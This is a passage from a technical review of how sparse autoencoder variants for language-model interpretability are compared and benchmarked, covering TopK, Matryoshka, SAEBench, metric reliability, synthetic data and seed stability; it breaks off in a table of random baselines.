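$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss when it predicts the next token, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstructed activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when all the activations are zero. Because setting them to zero ruins the model's predictions, even a poor reconstruction can get a high score. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with these reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

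Sparsity and reconstruction are also only proxies for readable latents. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation vector. It would have one active latent per input (an L0 of 1) and no reconstruction error, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both use this example to argue that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is not enough to show that latents are readable.

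### How Gao and colleagues tuned the baselines for TopK

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the plain ReLU SAE, Gated SAEs and ProLU, a threshold method closely related to JumpReLU. On GPT-2 small, they tried several settings for each baseline:

| Baseline | Learning rates | Penalty strengths | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 5 | 2 schedules for reviving latents that had stopped activating |
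| Gated | 3 | 5 | – |
| ProLU | 3 | 6 | 2 ways of approximating the gradient |

The penalty strengths do not really count as tuning, because each one gives a different L0 and the team needed several to draw the curve. So at any given sparsity, the team tried three or four learning rates for a baseline and sometimes varied one other setting. This is not much tuning, but it is more than a baseline gets when its score is copied from an older paper. Gao and colleagues also tuned TopK's learning rate on small SAEs and extrapolated the best values to larger ones.

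TopK came with other changes, including an extra loss term that revives dead latents (latents that never activate). These changes could have given it an unfair advantage, but the baselines had a similar number of dead latents or fewer. Gao and colleagues also checked how much of TopK's lead over ReLU came from avoiding shrinkage. They kept each SAE's choice of active latents and adjusted only their values to minimize the error. This closed only part of the gap, so TopK probably also chooses better latents.

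TopK's advantage over Gated, the strongest baseline, was less clear than the paper's summary suggests in giving TopK "the best performance overall". With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU but only about as well as Gated. With 131,072 latents, it disturbed the language model's predictions less than the other three at the same sparsity. The comparison on GPT-4 gave similar results, though the team was less confident in those runs.

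Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty, then keeping only its largest latents when using it, sometimes gave a better trade-off than training with a stronger penalty. Some of TopK's advantage over ReLU may therefore come from how the SAE is used after training.

### How Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka

Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a problem that the usual trade-off curve doesn't show. Suppose an SAE has one latent for female words and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "female" direction to the "Lily" latent and turning off the general latent for that name. Reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but the general latent now represents "female words except Lily". Absorption tends to get worse in larger dictionaries, which have more specialized latents.

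The Matryoshka loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the formula omits the term that revives dead latents. In the main experiment, $M$ contained five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. If the "Lily" latent comes late in the list, the smaller dictionaries must represent the name without it, so the general latent for female words has to stay active.

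Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The table compares Matryoshka with BatchTopK, which has the same activation function but no nesting, at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to represent a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |

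Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. The baselines were existing SAEs from SAEBench, and Bussmann and colleagues trained their own SAEs with the same hyperparameters and the same data in the same order. This rules out many accidental differences, but as with the optimizers Lion and AdamW, using the same hyperparameters doesn't mean the methods were equally tuned.

Bussmann and colleagues also tried a few more designs for Matryoshka than for its rivals. They compared different numbers of nested dictionaries, fixed and random dictionary sizes, two weightings of the loss, and a version that kept larger dictionaries from influencing smaller ones. They judged these designs on the same layer of Gemma and many of the same metrics as in the main comparison, which is a mild form of test-set feedback. Trying a handful of designs this way might produce a small false gain, but it could hardly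 explain a drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

BatchTopK is a Matryoshka SAE with a single dictionary, so by the inclusion argument from the optimizer studies, a fully tuned Matryoshka SAE can't do worse than BatchTopK on any chosen metric. In a shorter test with nested dictionaries, giving more weight to the largest one brought the language model's loss close to BatchTopK's but made absorption worse. Low loss and low absorption therefore seem to conflict when dictionaries are nested, and better tuning may not remove the conflict.

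Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on a small model trained only on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. They did about as well as four other SAEs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

### SAEBench

SAEBench is the largest of these comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures: the plain ReLU SAE and the six variants in the first table. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a middle layer of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They then scored the SAEs on eight metrics. The last column shows where Matryoshka did best with the largest dictionary on Gemma, at an L0 of 40 to 200:

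| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model can still predict text from the reconstructed activations | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it is active | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a profession | Yes |
| Feature absorption | Whether the latents for a first letter miss some of the words that start with it | Yes |
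| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category leaves other categories intact | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about Paris, such as its country, without altering its language | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether turning down some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but little else | No |

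SCR is one of the metrics on which the architectures differ most. The team trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. They then remove the latents most tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession would reach 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

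The ranking by reconstruction was different. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, though P-annealing and ReLU remained behind. Much of the competition to improve the trade-off curve has therefore been for an advantage that matters mainly in very sparse SAEs. The curve also predicts other qualities poorly. For example, P-annealing recovered less loss than Gated but had consistently less absorption.

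Plain ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they had the best scores on sparse probing with one latent. The architectures differ little on that metric, however, and researchers usually prefer an L0 between 20 and 200.

Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every architecture, but they generally worsened absorption and SCR, with Matryoshka as the main exception. Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka the only architecture whose disentanglement (its separation of independent concepts) improves with size, but their detailed results show that ReLU's SCR score also rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, from a much lower level.

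On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The advantage could also be specific to Gemma, and testing a third model of similar size would help tell which explanation is right.

### SAEBench as an audit

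The table scores SAEBench on five parts of an audit:

| Part | What SAEBench did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 500 million tokens of the same text, in the same order | Met |
| Matched sparsity | Six L0 targets from 20 to 640, which SAEs trained with a penalty could miss | Mostly met |
| Tuning per architecture | One learning rate (0.0003), schedule and batch size for all | Not met |
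| Training seeds | No repeated runs reported | Not met |
| Independence | The team included inventors of five of the seven architectures | Weak |

The lack of tuning is the most serious gap. In the LoRA audit, whether PiSSA or plain LoRA came out ahead depended on which learning rate they shared. SAEBench does not rule out a similar effect among SAEs, so tuning might change the order of BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated on loss recovered.

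Using the same training settings for every dictionary size can also distort comparisons between sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents lowers that limit by a factor of four. They also found that the training data needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs about five times as much data. SAEBench kept both the learning rate and the amount of data constant, so its largest SAEs may have been undertrained.

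This probably doesn't explain why absorption got worse. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope, a separately trained collection of SAEs with up to a million latents, and found that absorption, SCR and TPP scores got worse in its larger dictionaries too.

The suite can include few repeat runs with different seeds, because it has just over 200 SAEs and there are 252 combinations of seven architectures, three sizes, two models and six sparsity targets. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several sparsity levels to distinguish real improvements from noise, which partly makes up for the missing seeds. If the seven architectures were equally good and differed only by independent luck in training, the chance that the same one would come first at all three targets between 40 and 200 would be 1 in 49. A consistent lead is therefore fairly good evidence that an architecture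 is better, though a lead at a single target means little.

This argument applies only to luck in training. All the SAEs are tested on the same concepts, and if these happen to suit one architecture, that architecture will lead at every sparsity level. Later studies have directly tested how reliable the metrics are, which is a separate question.

Members of the SAEBench team helped invent every variant it compared except the plain ReLU SAE and TopK. Karvonen and Neel Nanda, who helped supervise SAEBench, are among the inventors of the winner, Matryoshka. But Nanda also helped invent Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, and Karvonen helped invent P-annealing, which did badly on reconstruction. Since the team helped invent most of the losing variants too, a simple preference for its own methods can't explain the ranking.

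SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, though, use the same baseline SAEs, the same metrics and the same layer of Gemma, so they don't count as two independent confirmations. Together they are good evidence that nesting reduces absorption in that layer, because the effect is very large and the method was designed to produce it. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical SAEs on absorption and SCR at 30–40%. The evidence for ranking the other variants is much weaker.

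### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Researchers want interpretable latents partly so that they can use them to steer models. To steer a model towards talking about cake, for instance, they add the direction of a "cake" latent to its activations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering.

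They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. To measure steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE, and a language model gave the resulting text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero, which penalizes steering that forces the concept into the text but makes it unreadable.

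Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of SAEs using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. They found a $\tau$ of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this agreement may reflect sparsity. When the team compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average $\tau$ fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The association was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and slightly negative in the two densest groups. Someone choosing between two variants at the same sparsity therefore learns little about steering from their interpretability scores.

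The study may underestimate the relationship because noise in either score pulls $\tau$ towards zero. The final steering scores used only five instructions per concept, as another five were reserved for choosing how strongly to steer.

Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also developed a way to select the useful ones. They amplify each latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. Choosing latents with large changes improved steering scores by 52.5% on average over an earlier selection method. With these latents, the association between interpretability and steering disappeared. However, according to the team's outline of the analysis, this last comparison was between interpretability and the gain in steering. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, which could hide a real association.

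None of the four researchers invented any of the five architectures, so the study is more independent than SAEBench. But like SAEBench, it has no repeated seeds, since its 90 SAEs include only one per combination. It also leaves out Matryoshka, so its results on two additional language models don't show whether Matryoshka's advantage extends beyond Gemma-2-2B.

### Variants since SAEBench

SAEBench has given researchers a common protocol for comparing sparse autoencoders, and new variants continue to appear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the Matryoshka design because nesting alone doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same useful latents.

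*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows how inventors now test such changes. Each latent has an encoder row, $w_e$, which detects the concept, and a decoder column, $w_d$, which adds it to the reconstruction. Suppose there is a single latent and the activation is exactly $a\,w_d$. The encoder then produces $a\,(w_e \cdot w_d)$, and perfect reconstruction requires this to equal $a$, so $w_e \cdot w_d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, the product is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for others. Aligned training forces it to be 1 for every latent, without adding a hyperparameter.

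Brzozowski and Chung applied the change to ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, using the same layers and dictionary sizes as SAEBench and comparing results at matched L0. Testing the same change in several architectures is a good design because it shows whether the gain depends on the architecture. Most training runs used 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as SAEBench, but Brzozowski and Chung also repeated the comparison with 500 million.

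Aligned training generally improved reconstruction. It also reduced dead latents, from about 20% in small ReLU SAEs to almost none, and made SAEs trained from different seeds more alike. The exceptions were minor. In a test with three seeds, P-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss in the sparsest SAEs than P-annealing combined with aligned training.

The results on SCR, the only disentanglement metric in the main experiments, were mixed. Aligned training did better at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard SAE was slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training led above that. A higher L0 means that more latents are active, so alignment helped on Gemma only when the SAE was less selective, and its benefit there is doubtful for the sparse SAEs that most researchers use. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the results differently, concluding that alignment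 helps more when the SAE must be more selective.

Their main experiments leave out Matryoshka, the strongest rival on disentanglement, and the absorption metric, on which Matryoshka gained the most. A method's inventors can follow a shared protocol and still choose which of the protocol's rival methods and metrics to emphasize.

A smaller comparison had yet another winner, the Gated SAE. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested eight SAE architectures on OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. They wanted to detect illegal moves from changes in the model's activations. Given one illegal and one legal move, their detector scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time with the raw activations and about 75% with the Gated SAE. Hindupur and Ba helped invent SpaDE, one of the architectures that Gated beat, so the result is unlikely to reflect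 a preference for their own method. However, the comparison covers only one task on one small model, and it again omits Matryoshka.

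## Can the benchmarks tell sparse autoencoders apart?

An audit of GANs can rely on FID to some degree, because FID compares generated images with real ones. Sparse autoencoders have no such reference, because nobody knows a language model's true features. SAEBench instead uses proxy metrics, such as whether a single latent can identify a person's profession. Even an audit that tunes every SAE variant equally can therefore rank them wrongly if the metrics are too noisy or respond to something other than the quality of the latents.

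*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests six of SAEBench's evaluations: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two forms of sparse probing. The original form uses five data sets, and a later one, sae-probes, uses 113. The audit leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models. Chanin helped create SAEBench, which makes the criticism more credible, although part of the audit relies on another benchmark that Chanin co-created.

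Most of these evaluations use a chosen number of latents. The probing tests train a classifier on the $k$ latents that best predict a concept. SCR and TPP remove the $N$ latents most closely tied to a concept, and $N$ is usually 10.

### Scoring one SAE five times

The simplest test is to evaluate one SAE repeatedly. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on a published SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in its score was noise from the evaluation.

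How far apart must two SAEs score before the gap means anything? If one score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, a gap of $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ would be significant at the 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

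$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | – | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | – | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
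| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 0.04 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.01 between two SAEs is large enough to be reliable on sae-probes, but not on the original sparse probing benchmark with one latent. On TPP with ten latents, the minimum reliable difference is larger than this SAE's score, so a single run isn't enough to distinguish the SAE from one that scored zero.

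Averaging several runs per SAE lowers these thresholds. Chanin puts them at about $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the paper's formula gives about $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$. The thresholds account only for scoring noise. A gap above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ, but their architectures may still be equally good, because retraining either SAE would produce a different one.

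### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, both forms of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score improved. But SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. With the usual ten latents removed, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

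Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a faulty metric, because training should make an SAE better. Training does directly improve reconstruction, but it is less certain to improve other qualities. For example, absorption helps an SAE stay sparse, so further training could increase absorption. This may be why SCR scores with ten latents fell for BatchTopK, which is prone to absorption, but not for Matryoshka, which was designed to prevent it. Absorption is a less convincing explanation for the falls with 50 or more latents, since those affected both designs.

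Chanin adds that the falling scores imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the measured trends exclude the first 100 million tokens, so they show only that later checkpoints scored worse than earlier ones. In a separate test by Chanin with ten latents, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP.

### Telling similar variants apart

People who design SAEs often need to compare versions that differ only slightly. To test whether the metrics can distinguish such versions, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which drew one, two, three or four nested dictionary sizes at each training step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, for a total of 12 SAEs.

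The evaluations gave 34 scores per SAE, counting different values of $k$ and $N$ separately. Chanin divided the variance of each score into three parts: differences between versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and changes between snapshots of the same run. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. In simulations with pure noise, that happened less than once in a thousand trials.

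Four of the seven are basic measurements. Three of these are closely related measures of reconstruction, and the fourth is the share of latents that ever activate. The rest of the seven are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

Even this short list may be too long, because the simulation treats all 108 values of a score as independent, although the nine snapshots from one training run share that run's random variation. An ordinary analysis of variance can account for this by using one average per run. With Chanin's published figures, this analysis still shows a difference between the versions on both sae-probes scores, with p-values of about 0.01 or less. For RAVEL, the p-value is slightly above 0.1.

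A sound metric could still fail to separate the versions, since they may be equally good at what it measures. The reconstruction measures ranked the versions in the same order with every seed, so they do differ in some way. But nobody knows whether any version has better latents.

Nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, had a different winner for each of the three seeds. Picking winners at random would produce this result 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 scores. Chanin accepts that the count is not evidence by itself.

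The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but only 0.08 for the four similar versions. Someone who makes a small change to an SAE can therefore probably find a metric on which it looks like an improvement.

### Synthetic data with known features

None of these tests can show whether a high score means better latents. For that, researchers need activations whose true features they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate such activations artificially. Their standard data set has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of only 768 dimensions, so the directions overlap. They produce each activation in three steps:

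1. Draw the active features at random. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to appear together.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. At most one of the four siblings can be active at a time.
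3. Give each active feature a strength $c_i$ and add up the directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAE receives only the result $a$, and the researchers then compare its latents with the features they put in.

One score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of latents and true features. It matches them one to one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity of the pairs. Suppose latent A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.7 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives an average of 0.5. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 0.75, which is the MCC.

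The other score, F1, measures whether latents activate at the right times. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its closest true feature is present. Recall is the share of that feature's appearances in which the latent activates. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 give an F1 of about 0.85.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 overall despite its poor reconstruction, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly tied. For most architectures, the scores hardly varied between seeds, so small differences are much easier to detect than in SAEBench. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression trained on the true labels.

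Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite problem to Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1. Most SAEs choose all their active latents at once, but Matching Pursuit picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The other SAEs then reconstructed less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. It was apparently fitting the accidental overlaps between features instead of the features themselves. Researchers who measured only reconstruction would have reported this as progress.

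### Does the hierarchy favour Matryoshka?

Matryoshka's lead in this benchmark is less surprising given how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data. Its nested dictionaries are meant to keep general concepts separate from specific ones, and the data contain that kind of structure. The features outside the trees are also the rarest, so the 4,096 most common features, which an SAE of this size would be expected to learn, all belong to trees. Matryoshka's three smaller dictionaries had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, matching the number of features in the top three levels of the trees. It also used a loss for reviving dead latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted to nested dictionaries, which helped most at low L0.

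Matryoshka's lead probably doesn't depend on the matching sizes, because it also had the best MCC and F1 on data with deeper trees, where each feature had two children and the levels were of different sizes. It kept its lead in most of the other variations, although the plain ReLU SAE had the best MCC when the features' strengths varied greatly. But every version of the data contained a hierarchy. Running the benchmark on features without one would show whether Matryoshka has any advantage beyond handling hierarchies.

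Building in a hierarchy is reasonable, because many concepts in language are hierarchical. The result is good evidence that Matryoshka handles hierarchical features better, but it doesn't measure how common this structure is in a real language model's activations.

### Do SAEBench's metrics track the truth?

Chanin used the synthetic data to check the metrics. The test covered 35 SAEs (five architectures at seven L0 values each) and artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. It could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL because they need real text.

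Sparse probing did well. When the concept was a combination of a common and a rare feature, the scores with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.82 with MCC. The other two metrics depended heavily on how many latents the test removed:

| Correlation with MCC | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, features the SAE should learn | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for it to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
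| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With the usual ten latents, TPP was unrelated to MCC for the features it was supposed to test. It tracked MCC better for features that the SAE had no room to learn, so it must be measuring something else. SCR with 500 latents gave better SAEs lower scores.

SCR with ten latents had a correlation of 0.65 but failed another check. Chanin constructed a perfect SAE whose latents had exactly the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. This "oracle" scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with only one or two latents. The test removes ten anyway, and the others may carry information the classifier needs.

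Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of the synthetic data. This is weak evidence because each new variation had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The main test used 35 SAEs, but MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 increases, so some of the correlations may reflect sparsity and would be weaker among SAEs with the same L0.

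Another serious flaw in the probing metrics is that they ignore the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each latent still activated on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Probing and automated interpretability scores barely changed, because they use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL's disentanglement score from 0.697 to 0.290.

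Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric and advises against SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR with ten latents is more mixed. If both are dropped, RAVEL is the only remaining evaluation of the six that detects a broken decoder. A good sae-probes score is therefore not enough for steering, which relies on the decoder directions.

### What remains of Matryoshka's lead?

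Matryoshka came first on five of the eight SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, it leads on three of six: sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption.

The sparse-probing lead is the least convincing. The architectures' scores were close, and two SAEs need to differ by about 0.035 for a single comparison with one latent to be reliable. In Chanin's experiment with four versions of Matryoshka, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in this score and the version for 5%. RAVEL's disentanglement score has little scoring noise, but the seed still mattered as much as the version.

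The lead on absorption is far larger. Bussmann and colleagues found a gap of 0.44 between Matryoshka and BatchTopK. Chanin did not test how noisy this metric is, but by the rule of 3.93 standard deviations, the noise would need a standard deviation above 0.11 to make that gap unreliable. The largest standard deviation for any metric on the four published SAEs in the audit was 0.060. Scoring noise is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, though the metric might still be a poor measure of absorption.

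Most of what remains is a large improvement on the specific problem Matryoshka was designed to solve. Its advantage on synthetic data also involves hierarchical features. There is much less evidence that it is a better SAE in general. Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of its advantage on absorption and SCR also needs re-examining, because half of it relies on a metric that Chanin advises against.

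### Do the same latents return with a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that retraining an SAE with a different seed often gives different latents. If SAEs recovered a model's true features, the latents should be roughly the same each time. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. The same problem appeared in three language models and several SAE architectures. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

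In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, to see which latents reappeared. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the other study's 30%, but these SAEs had an eighth as many latents and were trained on a different language model, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree.

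The average hides a split. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the architecture:

| Architecture | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
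| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels. At these similar L0 values, the architectures that reconstruct best are the least stable. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity. The plain ReLU SAE, which came last on several SAEBench metrics, would therefore rank first on reproducibility. Stability is not enough either, since an SAE could find the same uninformative latents every time.

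Individual unstable latents seem to matter less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents reduced reconstruction quality much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The individual latents differed between seeds, but they were not simply noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Suppose a model uses many directions in a plane. Latents pointing north and east can describe the plane about as well as latents pointing north-east and south-east, so training with a different seed may produce a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, with 80 features in unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane. The unrestricted features returned almost every time, and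 those in the plane only about 25% of the time. They acknowledge that this shows one way instability can arise and that there may be others.

Each trained SAE in a comparison between variants is therefore only one of many dictionaries the same method could have produced. Without repeated training runs, SAEBench's scores may partly reflect which dictionary each architecture happened to produce. More training doesn't fully solve this, since the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiments levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

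### Judging the dictionary as a whole

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argued that researchers keep adding metrics without agreeing on what a good SAE is for. They propose judging the whole set of latents as a basis of "atomic interpretable units", the basic terms in which someone could explain the model's behaviour. Such a set should meet five criteria:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
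- The latents cover all the relevant concepts.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

Most evaluations weight all latents equally when averaging over them. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents account for much of the activation, so an error in one of those distorts more explanations. They rank latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation, and examine latents from each quarter of the ranking separately.

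In their test, called DAME, a language model describes what a latent responds to. Another model then uses the description to rank three passages of text, one each with low, medium and high activation. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct description with a wrong one that reversed medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct one higher all 80 times, compared with at most 22 times for scoring rules based only on whether a latent is active.

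Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%. The deficit is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't have it, but it persisted when the team changed the language models or compared latents that were active equally often. Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. These results support checking dominant latents separately, although latents with a large share of the activation may not have a large effect on the model's output.

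The proposal doesn't yet show which variant is best. P-annealing had the highest DAME score in all four quarters, with Matryoshka behind it. But Zhang and Wang didn't match L0 across architectures, and they warn that matching it might reverse some of the patterns. DAME also relies on a language model's judgement, so it is still a proxy metric. Measuring its noise across training seeds and comparing it with known features at matched L0 would show whether it separates variants any better than the metrics in SAEBench.

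## Do sparse autoencoders beat random and simple baselines?

Ranking sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against one another can't show whether any of them is worth using, because a whole family of methods can improve steadily and still lose to an outside method, as neural recommenders did to simple nearest-neighbor methods. Some researchers have compared trained SAEs with SAEs that have random parts, to see how high a score is possible without much learning. Others have compared trained SAEs with simpler tools for the same job, such as a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations.

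### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by keeping part of an ordinary SAE at or near its random starting values:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds to the reconstruction | The encoder, which decides when a latent is active |
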